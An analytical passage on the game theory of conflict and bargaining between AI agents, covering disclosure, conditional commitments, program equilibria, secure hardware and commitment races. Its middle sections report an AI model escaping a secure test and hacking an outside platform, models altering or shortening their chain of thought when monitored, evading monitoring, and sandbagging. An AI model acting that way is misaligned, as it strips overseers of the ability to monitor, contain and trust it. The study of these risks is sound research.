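The replication tests don't measure how much more an agent could take from a rival if it had 1% more computing power, which is what Fearon's result depends on. The relationship may be smooth for most resources and jump for a few. In that case, agents could trade ordinary machines safely, while a dispute over one unusually important system might still lead to war.

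### An agent that its own side can replace

Powell also describes a shift in power within one side. A government may fight because victory would help it stay in office. This motive doesn't depend on destroying the enemy, so it could still lead indestructible agents to fight. An agent that is safe from its rivals may still be controlled by a team whose position is insecure.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a set of servers from B, and fighting would destroy a tenth of their value. Fighting is worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.54 and 0.64. Now suppose two teams at A's company compete for control. The team in charge gets 80% of whatever A obtains, and the other gets 20%. The current team has a 50% chance of staying in charge if A settles and a 90% chance if A fights and wins.

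If A settles, the current team can expect 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of what A receives. If A fights and wins, the team can expect 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Fighting is worth 0.54 × 0.74, or about 0.4, to the team. A settlement would have to give A about 0.8 to match that, and B won't offer more than 0.64, so the team chooses to fight.

The other team would gain from a settlement and would like to pay the current team to accept one, but it can't bind itself to keep paying once it is in charge. The company could remove the current team's motive to fight by choosing who will run A regardless of whether A fights. The current team would then expect the same percentage of A's winnings whether A fought or settled, so any settlement that benefited A would also benefit the team.

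## Would AI agents reveal enough to each other to avoid a fight?

Agents A and B may fight when A doesn't know how strong B is, because B would claim to be strong even if it were weak. This reasoning applies when B can offer only its word. But an AI agent might be able to let a rival inspect its code, count its machines or run test attacks on its defences. If the rival can check what it sees, this is called verifiable disclosure.

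Clifton distinguishes agents that can't prove what they know, perhaps because the proof would take too much computation, from agents that could prove it but would be worse off if they did. But an old argument in economics suggests that agents able to prove what they know would nearly always want to disclose it.

### Why silence looks like weakness

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the unravelling argument in 1981. Suppose B is strong, medium or weak, and a fight over a pool of size 1 would give it 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 on average. A considers each level equally likely. B can prove its level without using any resources, A knows this, and nobody can fake a proof. If B proves its level, the agents agree to give B the share it would win on average in a fight, and they avoid the damage. If B stays silent, A offers the average of what it thinks B might win.

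1. If no B ever disclosed anything, A would offer 0.5. A strong B can get 0.7 by proving its strength, so it does.
2. A silent B must now be medium or weak, so A offers 0.4. A medium B can get 0.5 by proving its level, so it does too.
3. Only a weak B still has a reason to stay silent. A realises this and offers 0.3, so the weak B gains nothing by hiding.

The argument works for any number of levels of strength, because the strongest of the silent agents can always do better by proving its strength. So A learns how strong B is, even if B is weak and would have preferred to keep that secret.

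This works only if agents can prove their strength without giving up much. If B would lose 0.05 in a fight, a strong B can get 0.65 by fighting, so it won't give up more than 0.05 to prove its strength. Agents that are hard to hurt will therefore give up very little to prove theirs.

A also has to know that B could prove its strength if it were strong. Otherwise, B might be silent because it is strong but can't prove it. Clifton warns that small improvements in the ability to disclose could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it.

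For example, suppose 80% of agents in B's position are strong and would get 0.7 from a fight, while the rest are weak and would get 0.4. Each side loses 0.05 by fighting, and A makes a final offer. If no agent can prove its strength, A offers 0.65 and every B accepts. Now suppose half of the strong agents can prove their strength and do so. Only two thirds of the remaining, silent agents are strong, so A does better by offering the silent agents 0.35. The strong agents without proof refuse, and 40% of all disputes end in a fight. If every strong agent had proof, there would again be no fights.

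Proof may not benefit B much, either. In this example, a B that proves its strength gets 0.65, the same as it would get by fighting, because A makes the final offer and keeps the rest. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, where the side that learns a secret offers the other only the least it would accept. In some equilibria, the side with the evidence is worse off than if it couldn't show that evidence. In our example, a weak B would get 0.65 if nobody could prove anything, but it gets 0.35 when A takes silence as a sign of weakness. An agent that didn't yet know how strong it would be could expect 0.65 without proofs and 0.59 with them, so it might choose not to develop a way to prove its strength.

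### When proof exposes a weakness

Unravelling can also fail because B can't prove its strength without revealing something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war. One has an army of unknown strength and a weak point in one of two places. If it lets in inspectors to assess the army, they will also learn where the weak point is.

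Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is strong, and the payoffs from a fight are the same as before. B also has a flaw in one of two systems. If A attacks the flawed system, A gains 0.04 and B loses 0.1, but if A attacks the other system, A loses 0.06. If A has to guess which system is flawed, it would lose 0.01 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack.

If a strong B allows an inspection, A offers it 0.65 and then exploits the flaw, which leaves B with 0.55. B can get 0.65 by refusing the inspection and fighting, so it refuses. A can't conclude from a refusal that B is weak, because a strong B refuses too. A therefore makes the low offer, and the two fight 70% of the time.

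If B could reveal its strength without revealing the flaw, the unravelling argument would work again. In an earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) suggest that this may be difficult for AI agents. An agent might have to share its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, and a network without cleanly separated parts could expose the strength and the flaw together.

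### Revealing a secret on conditions

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B reveals everything, but only if A has bound itself to give B the share B would win in a fight and not to exploit the flaw.

A strong B then gets 0.7 instead of the 0.65 it would get by fighting, and a weak B gets 0.4 instead of 0.35. A keeps 0.39 on average, compared with 0.37 if it makes the low offer and risks a fight. A weak B can't get 0.7 by lying, because A's commitment depends on what the inspection finds. In earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges, agents could make conditional commitments but couldn't prove anything, so every deal had to leave them with no reason to lie, a requirement that DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop.

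In the model, each agent chooses a commitment device, such as a program that reads the other agent's device and decides what to reveal and what to do. If both agents choose the agreed devices, B reveals its secrets and they divide the pool. If A chooses any other device, B's device reveals nothing and fights. Fighting a B of unknown strength is worth 0.34 to A on average, less than the 0.39 it gets by cooperating. If B departs from the agreement, A fights, and B loses 0.05 whether it is strong or weak. Neither agent can gain by changing its own device, so the agreement is an equilibrium.

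DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least as much as it could get while the others punished it and kept their secrets from it. Some of these outcomes waste nothing, so agents with these abilities always have an efficient equilibrium available. But they might not choose it, because fighting is also an equilibrium in this example. If each agent's device fights no matter what, neither agent can do better by changing its own device.

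Conditional disclosure could also help agents that are unsure of each other's resolve. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from economists who studied two firms bidding for a prize when both must pay their bids, win or lose. This kind of contest is closely related to a war of attrition. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both firms could prove how much they value it, but there is an equilibrium in which neither does.

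In that equilibrium, a firm that values the prize at 0.5 bids 0.125 and wins half the time, so it makes 0.125 on average. Suppose both firms could bind themselves to reveal their values and let the higher-value firm take the prize for a token bid. The same firm would then make almost 0.25 on average. The agreement has to be binding because the lower-value firm gets nothing and would otherwise be tempted to bid.

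If each agent's decision depends on the other's, their reasoning could become circular. The simplest solution is for each agent's program to check that the other program is the one it expects, but then two agents that both wanted peace could fight because they had written their programs differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an idea from the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, in which each program simulates the other and cooperates if it finds that the other would. The programs sometimes cooperate without completing this check, so that they don't simulate each other forever.

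A cheater can exploit skipped checks. If the programs skip them with a probability of 1%, the cheater can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. However, the simulations end for certain only when two levels in a row skip the checks, which takes about 10,000 levels on average. Raising the probability to 10% reduces that average to about 110 levels but raises the limit on the cheater's gain to 23%.

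### Copies in a secure box

Agents that share their code with each other may expose the secrets they want to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's code in full but can't do anything outside the box. They work out what the agents' commitments require and report only that. If a copy tries to send out something the other agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it.

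In the example, the copies could report that B is strong without revealing where its flaw is. A wouldn't need to promise not to exploit the flaw, because it wouldn't learn where to attack.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for selling inventions. An inventor has to show a buyer the invention to prove that it's worth paying for, but the buyer can then use it without paying. The title combines AI with NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement.

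The buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps outsiders from reading or changing what runs inside it. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything, including what the buyer's agent has learned.

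Suppose an invention is worth 1 with the buyer's investment and 0.4 without it. Without protection, the seller keeps the invention secret and gets 0.4. With the secure hardware, the two split the gain of 0.6 evenly, so the buyer pays 0.7 and gains 0.3. The agents may misjudge the price, but Stephenson and colleagues find that a cap on what the buyer's agent can spend preserves most of the benefit.

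This could help if A has found a flaw in B's defences but can't prove it without letting B repair it without paying. Inside the secure hardware, A's agent could show the flaw to B's agent, which would forget it if they couldn't agree on a price. Asking for a meeting could suggest that A had found a flaw, so the agents could meet on a fixed schedule, whether or not either had anything to show.

Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the agent asking for proof has to know which statements to ask about. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers that it's an elephant. Similarly, A might get proof that B repelled 80% of a set of test attacks without learning that B had rented extra machines for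 the day.

Secure hardware can also fail. Stephenson and colleagues make theft harder by dividing a secret among devices from several providers, so that k providers would have to collude to steal it. If each colluder has a probability p of triggering detection, and detection costs each of them C, the hardware can protect a secret worth up to kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.5, that limit is C if one provider can steal the secret alone and 21C if three must collude. This assumes that someone can enforce the penalty, which may be difficult if one of the rival agents controls the providers.

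The agents that most need secure hardware may also be the best at breaking it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a secure test in July and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape is a reason to be cautious about any secure environment meant to contain a capable agent, although a test environment is not the same as a trusted execution environment.

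### What indestructibility changes

None of these papers deals specifically with agents that can't destroy each other, so what follows is informal reasoning. An agent that could be destroyed might never agree to reveal a fatal weakness, because no peace deal would be worth the risk. An indestructible agent has less to lose by revealing a weakness. Its rival can exploit the weakness, but only for a limited gain if the agent can repair it.

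Suppose B would lose 0.5 in a fight. B can avoid the fight by proving its strength, but this would expose a flaw that lets A take 0.1 per period until B repairs it. With a discount factor of 0.9, B loses 0.47 if the repair takes six periods and 0.52 if it takes seven. B is willing to prove its strength, even without a promise from A, if it can repair the flaw within six periods. If A could use the flaw to destroy B, and B expected to earn 0.6 per period forever, B would risk losing 6 to save 0.5.

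A secret that can do only limited damage is also worth less to a thief, so secure hardware is more likely to protect it.

But if fights do less harm, B has less reason to disclose anything. If B would lose only 0.2 in a fight, it would disclose its strength only if it could repair the flaw within two periods. Running many copies doesn't necessarily help, because identical copies have the same flaw, and showing it to a rival once exposes them all.

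Some weaknesses may also be impossible to repair without changing how the agent makes decisions. To prove that it would hold out for a long time, B might have to show A how it decides when to quit. A could then simulate B to look for the easiest way to make it give in. This would be a serious problem in a war of attrition, where resolve matters most.

### When secrecy keeps the peace

More disclosure isn't always better for peace. Baliga and Sjöström showed in 2008 that ambiguity about a country's weapons can help prevent conflict, because an enemy may decide not to attack if it isn't sure whether the country is armed.

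Suppose A would gain 0.2 by attacking an unarmed agent but lose 0.3 by attacking an armed one. Half of the agents it might attack are armed, and A can't tell which. An attack would lose A 0.05 on average, so it attacks none of them. The armed agents have no need to prove they are armed, since A already leaves them alone. But if A could inspect them all, it would attack the unarmed ones unless they spent resources on weapons.

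If the agents could make binding agreements, an unarmed B could give A a little more than 0.2 in exchange for not attacking. Openness would then leave B with less but wouldn't cause a fight. So ambiguity is most useful for keeping the peace when agents can inspect each other but can't make binding agreements.

### How well can agents read each other?

Agents may also be unable to disclose information even when they want to. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure. There is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. AI systems also develop their own strategies during training, so people have little insight into how the systems will pursue their goals, and the systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. Goldstein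 adds that this uncertainty may make bluffing more effective.

Goldstein is writing about a war between AI and humanity, and some of his reasons depend on how different the two sides are. For example, he expects them to analyse data differently, but two AI agents trained in similar ways may not. Two agents may also be able to settle when B's strength is hard to measure. If B doesn't know its own strength any better than A does, they may share the same rough estimate and can base a settlement on it. Goldstein accepts this in principle but expects humans and AI systems to disagree.

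Clifton thinks there may be fundamental limits on what complex systems can disclose. The only way to learn how willing a system is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations. He also worries that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect a rival or design a more transparent successor. Even systems that could build such a successor might not do so if a rival could get ahead in the meantime.

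DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that present AI systems lack the abilities their solution requires. They also doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated.

Recent evidence on how well people can read AI systems mostly concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. A 2025 paper with several co-authors from OpenAI described chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

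It became less reliable the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. Monitorability is how well an observer can use this reasoning to tell what a model is doing.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether Astra could control its chain of thought when asked to. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

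Bensinger reports that Astra can't yet consistently hide its methods on more complicated problems. But the trend seems to be continuing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

A model that is harder to read isn't necessarily worse behaved. Financial Express reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI is also looking into other methods, including monitoring a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Copies in a secure box might be able to use such methods on each other, since they would have access to each other's full code.

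These tests measure how well a developer can monitor its own model, so they apply only indirectly to disclosure between rivals. Still, they suggest that A shouldn't treat B's written reasoning as proof of B's resolve. If B can alter its reasoning on request, it could make itself look much more stubborn than it is.

Strength may be easier to prove, because A doesn't have to understand B's reasoning to see whether B can repel an attack. OpenAI's tests found cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it could, but a strong B that wants a better deal has no reason to look weak. It's much harder for a weak B to look strong by passing a difficult test, unless it gets outside help.

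However, conditional disclosure also requires B to know that A will keep its side of the agreement, which tests of A's capabilities won't show. Unless secure hardware keeps B's vulnerabilities hidden from A, B needs some way to check that A's commitment is binding before revealing them.

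## Can binding commitments secure a deal, even over something indivisible?

If A's commitment were a program that B could read, B could check whether it was binding. People make promises credible with contracts, treaties and audits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, points out that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans can't.

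### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B each have tools for attacking the other and must decide whether to dismantle them. If both do, each gets 0.5 per period. If neither does, each has to spend 0.1 on defence, leaving 0.4. If only one keeps its tools, it can steal from the other.

| | B dismantles its tools | B keeps its tools |
|---|---|---|
| A dismantles its tools | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets 0.2, B gets 0.6 |
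| A keeps its tools | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.2 | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.4 |

A does better by keeping its tools whatever B does, since 0.6 is more than 0.5 and 0.4 is more than 0.2. The same goes for B. If they decide only once and can't bind themselves, both keep their tools and get 0.4 each, though both would prefer 0.5. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that the agents could escape it by handing the decision to programs that read each other before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither agent could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose both agents submit the same program, which dismantles its agent's tools if the other program is identical and keeps them otherwise. The programs match, so both agents disarm and get 0.5. If B submits a program that doesn't match, A's program keeps A's tools,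 and B gets 0.4 at most. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A.

This works only if the programs control the tools. If B could take back control after A's program had read B's, the agents would face the original dilemma again.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls such equilibria "extremely fragile", since an extra space in the code would break them.

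*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) discuss one called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In the disarmament example, it would dismantle the tools if it found a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program would do the same. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, nobody can trick DupocBot into disarming alone.

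It isn't obvious what happens when two DupocBots meet, since each needs a proof about the other before it will disarm. Andrew Critch and his co-authors showed in 2022 that both disarm if the maximum length is large enough. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove that "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs disarm". If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and disarm, so X would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. (The full argument also has to keep track of how long the proofs are.)

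Cooper and colleagues object that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. They prefer programs that simulate each other, the approach from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted for disclosing secrets. But with three agents, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and this may never end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program control the random numbers that its simulations receive, so that every simulation stops sooner than the one that started it. They also prove that unless the agents share a source of random numbers, simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

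Access to a rival's code doesn't guarantee honest behaviour. Language models in games like these have been both cooperative and deceptive, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

### How much commitments can achieve

Conditional commitments can help with much more than disarmament. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, prove that they allow two agents to reach any possible outcome that gives each at least as much as it can guarantee itself. The commitments are voluntary, since either agent can choose not to make one. (Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because many of them knew the original one before anybody published it.)

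In the disarmament example, each agent can guarantee itself 0.4 by keeping its tools, so they can commit to disarming and get 0.5 each. But they could also commit to a lottery in which both disarm two thirds of the time and only B disarms the rest of the time. On average, A then gets about 0.53 and B gets 0.4. This is also an equilibrium, because B can't get more than 0.4 by withdrawing. So good deals exist, but the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will choose, and they may fight if they bind themselves to different ones.

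The theorem also requires complete information, so both agents must know everything relevant about the situation, including each other's payoffs. Without it, commitments can secure only deals that give neither agent a reason to lie, as Forges proves in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013).

Each agent's commitment has to depend on the other's, which can make the two impossible to keep together. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, since each would have to be $50 lower than the other. The solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of on what the other side ends up doing. If each shop has to specify a price for every advertisement its competitor might place, the two advertisements always determine both prices.

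People can make such commitments without any code. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards tough ones. If the lawyers know each other's type, both spouses can hire flexible lawyers and settle, and neither gains by switching to a tough one.

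### Keeping a promise after becoming stronger

Commitments could also prevent the war in which A attacked because B was about to install a powerful update. Both would have been better off if B could have bound itself to give A 70% of the income forever. They could submit programs that give A this share for as long as A doesn't attack.

Once B has the update, it will wish it hadn't agreed to this, because keeping the promise is worth 3 to B and it could get 5.5 by fighting. The program therefore has to control the payments in a way that B can't undo once B is stronger. If installing the update also replaces the program, the promise is worthless. B could put up a deposit that it would lose if it ever stopped paying, but the deposit would have to be worth more than 2.5, and someone would have to keep it safe from B after the update.

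Kalai and colleagues treat their commitment devices as mathematical objects and leave open where real ones would come from. An outsider might supply them, or the players might create their own. A court or a data-centre company could perhaps enforce a promise between two commercial AI agents. But agents too powerful for any outsider to control would have to find their own way to enforce promises.

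### A successor that carries out the treaty

One method would be for the agents to build a joint successor and transfer their resources to it. In what Clifton calls a "value handshake", the successor's goal would be to follow the agents' treaty. B couldn't break its promise to share the income because it would no longer control that income, and the update would strengthen the successor instead of B.

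Suppose each agent starts with half of a pool of size 1, and they take turns transferring 0.01 to the successor. If B stops after one of A's transfers, A has given only 0.01 more than B and can stop too. Until the successor holds a third of the pool, it has less than either agent and might be easy to rob. Later, it can enforce the treaty itself, for example by taking 0.02 worth of benefits from an agent for every 0.01 the agent held back.

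These numbers only illustrate how a transfer might go, because Clifton mentions the idea only briefly. Each agent would also need to be sure that the other hadn't given itself a secret way to take over the successor, which would be much harder to check than a one-page program.

### Things that can't be shared

A treaty that divides an income doesn't help if the agents want something indivisible. Fearon doubts that indivisibility causes many wars, because rivals can usually make a trade. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Even rival candidates for a throne could take turns. Fearon doubts that anyone proposed this for the Spanish throne before the dispute over it led to the Franco-Prussian War, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions.

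Sacred places may be an exception. Powell cites the political scientist Ron Hassner, who argues that people often see them as inherently indivisible. Hassner also thinks that disputed territory comes to seem indivisible as a dispute drags on. That would be worrying for agents that can keep a dispute going forever, though AI agents may not see territory the way people do.

Two AI agents might both want control of a single system, such as the software that runs a power grid, or disagree about the goals of a new model they are helping to train. They could agree to make every decision jointly, but then either could block a decision, and they might never decide anything.

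Payments can still help if the agents also care about something divisible. Suppose control of a system is worth 1 per period to either agent, so permanent control is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. A would win a fight for permanent control 60% of the time, and fighting costs each agent 1. Fighting is then worth 5 to A and 3 to B.

If A takes the system and gives B 0.4 in computing power every period, A gets 6 and B gets 4. A keeps up the transfers because B would otherwise fight, and B doesn't attack because it would lose them. This deal doesn't need a binding commitment as long as neither the system nor the transfers change the balance of power. But no transfer can compensate an agent that cares only about controlling that one system.

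### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Powell argues that even a truly indivisible stake doesn't explain why two sides would fight. In the example, a fight gives the system to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, 1 more for each than fighting, because both would avoid the losses from a fight. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars between families.

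A lottery also helps agents that like to gamble. When A and B valued a share x at x squared, no division of the prize satisfied both. But if a lottery for the whole prize gave each agent the same chance of winning as war, it would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both would prefer it to war, which would be worth only 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B.

The agents can run a fair lottery without a referee. In Kalai and colleagues' version, each side submits a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. One side wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they don't. If either side chooses at random, the odds are even whatever the other does. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. For example, each side can publish a huge number that is the product of either two or three primes, and later reveal how many it used. In practice, nobody else can work out how many beforehand.

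For odds of 60 to 40, each agent could secretly choose a digit from 0 to 9. They would add the two digits, and A would win if the last digit of the total was 5 or less.

Agents can get more by randomising together than by randomising separately. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, each side can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. If they toss one coin to decide who relinquishes, each gets 5 on average. If they randomised separately, they would sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. The most they could both average is then about 3.1, by each fighting five times out of eight.

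Powell argues that the real difficulty is making the loser accept the result. If A wins the lottery for the system, B gets nothing but could still expect 3 from a fight. If B wins, A could still expect 5 from a fight. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

An indestructible agent that loses a lottery or a fight can always reopen the dispute, whereas a war that destroys the loser prevents it from trying again. The commitment to respect the lottery therefore has to last as long as the system is worth fighting for. If it expired after ten periods, the loser would have a reason to fight in the eleventh.

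However, a fight is less tempting if the loser can recover. Suppose B loses the lottery and could seize the system by force, but A would take it back after a few periods. B has a 40% chance of winning the fight, so it gains by attacking only if it could hold the system for at least three periods. Three periods are worth 2.71, and a 40% chance of them is worth 1.08, slightly more than the cost of the fight. If A lost the lottery instead, it would need to hold the system for only two periods, because it has a 60% chance of winning.

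The agents could also hold a new lottery every period, so that the loser could still win later. After losing a draw, A could expect 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 from future draws, and B could expect 3.6. Both would rather wait for the next draw than fight, even if a victory would be permanent. If they drew lots only every two periods, A could expect just 4.86 after a loss, so it would fight. Even frequent lotteries fail if the agents can make the decision only once, or if the current winner can use the system to lock the other out.

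Agents that can only hurt each other might not need a binding commitment. The war of attrition between evenly matched agents has equilibria in which one agent is sure to hold out and the other gives in immediately. A coin toss could decide which agent holds out. If both expect the winner of the toss to fight for as long as necessary, the loser would only waste resources by fighting. But the loser has to keep believing that the winner will hold out, and if it isn't sure, it might fight to find out.

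### Copies that never signed

Hidden backups can make an agent indestructible, but they also make its promises harder to trust. A might inspect one copy of B, confirm that its commitment is binding, and sign a treaty that B's other copies are free to ignore. Even if B didn't plan to cheat, the copy that signed the treaty might crash and be replaced by a backup from the week before, which wouldn't have the commitment.

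This objection is informal. Kalai and colleagues raise a related question about commitments that the other side can't fully observe, and cite conflicting answers. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that secretly delegating a decision couldn't really change the equilibrium of a game. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could make a large difference under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

In the disarmament example, A gets 0.5 if B really disarms, 0.2 if a hidden copy of B keeps its tools, and 0.4 if there is no treaty. A should therefore sign only if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that B has a hidden armed copy. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and it also led to more cooperation when successful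 programs became more common over time.

B could show A all of its backups, but then A would know where to find them, and B might no longer be indestructible. Even then, A couldn't be sure it had seen them all.

If a treaty controls the computing power, money and accounts that copies would need to fight, it might not have to bind every copy. If A and B hand almost everything to a joint successor, their hidden copies will have little to fight with. But a small copy might still find a flaw in the successor's defences and steal what it needs.

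B could also put up a deposit that it would lose if any of its copies attacked. A wouldn't have to find the copies in advance, but someone would have to establish who was responsible for an attack. B could blame a stranger, and A could fake an attack to make B lose the deposit.

If A can detect cheating quickly, the threat of rearming may be enough to keep B to the deal. Suppose a hidden armed copy lets B earn 0.6 per period instead of 0.5 until A notices, after which both agents rearm and get 0.4 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, B gains by cheating only if it goes undetected for at least seven periods.

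A might also learn something about the other copies by inspecting one. If B's training made it keep its promises, every backup of the trained system should too, including those A never sees. But B could secretly retrain a backup, and an agent that could help design a successor could probably do that.

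## When do binding commitments cause conflict instead of preventing it?

An agent that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a demand. If agent A can prove to agent B that it will fight rather than accept less than 70% of a pool, B does best to take the other 30%. But if B has already bound itself to demand 70% as well, they will fight, even if they know each other's strength perfectly and always keep their word.

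### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why a bargainer might want to give up the freedom to compromise. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. (The seller could also look for the third party and pay it to cancel the bet.)

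Schelling imagines a culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two bargainers know each other's limits, whoever makes a firm offer first wins, because the other can only accept or reject it. But if they have to bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it, while the other side doesn't know about it until the letter arrives. If the buyer signs a promise to pay no more than $16,000 on the same day that the seller signs a promise to accept no less than $19,000, both are bound and there is no sale.

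Binding commitments cause conflict when they are incompatible, meaning that the two sides' demands together exceed what there is to divide. This can happen when the only thing each side doesn't know is whether the other has already committed, even if neither lies, misjudges the other's limits or breaks a promise.

AI agents can exchange messages quickly, but they also need time to check that a commitment is real. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either has verified what the other has done. If verification means studying a large program, it could take long enough for this to happen even when messages arrive instantly.

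### Conflict as a calculated risk

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's idea into a model in 1982. In the model, each side decides whether to try to bind itself, without knowing whether the attempt will work. For example, a government might send soldiers into disputed territory to commit itself, then find it can still withdraw them without losing face.

Suppose A and B are dividing a pool of size 1. Each can try to bind itself to demand 0.7, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one agent succeeds, it gets 0.7 and the other accepts 0.3. If neither does, they split the pool equally. If both do, they fight and get nothing.

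A's attempt to bind itself matters only if it succeeds. If B isn't bound, A then gets 0.7 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.2. If B is bound, A gets nothing instead of 0.3, a loss of 0.3. Trying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B is bound is less than 0.4.

Suppose each agent's attempt to bind itself succeeds with probability q, and the agents fight if both become bound. If q is below 0.4, A does better by trying even if B always tries. Both agents therefore always try, and they fight with probability q². If q is above 0.4, A would rather stay flexible if B always tries. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent then tries just often enough to be bound 40% of the time, so they fight with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

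| Chance that an attempt succeeds | How often each agent tries | Chance of a fight | Average share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | always | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | always | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 50% of the time | 16% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 40% of the time | 16% | 0.42 |

As agents get better at binding themselves, the risk of conflict therefore rises at first and then stays constant. Each agent would have had 0.5 if neither could bind itself.

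When q is above 0.4, there are also two equilibria without conflict, in which one agent always tries to commit and the other never does. If commitment is certain to succeed, the agent that tries gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. But each agent would rather be the one that tries. They could toss a coin to decide, as long as they did so before either had bound itself.

The 16% limit also depends on the size of the demand. If the agents could bind themselves to demand 0.9, trying to do so would be worthwhile unless the rival was bound more than 80% of the time, and the chance of a fight could reach 64%. An agent has reason to demand this much because the size of its demand matters only when its rival isn't bound.

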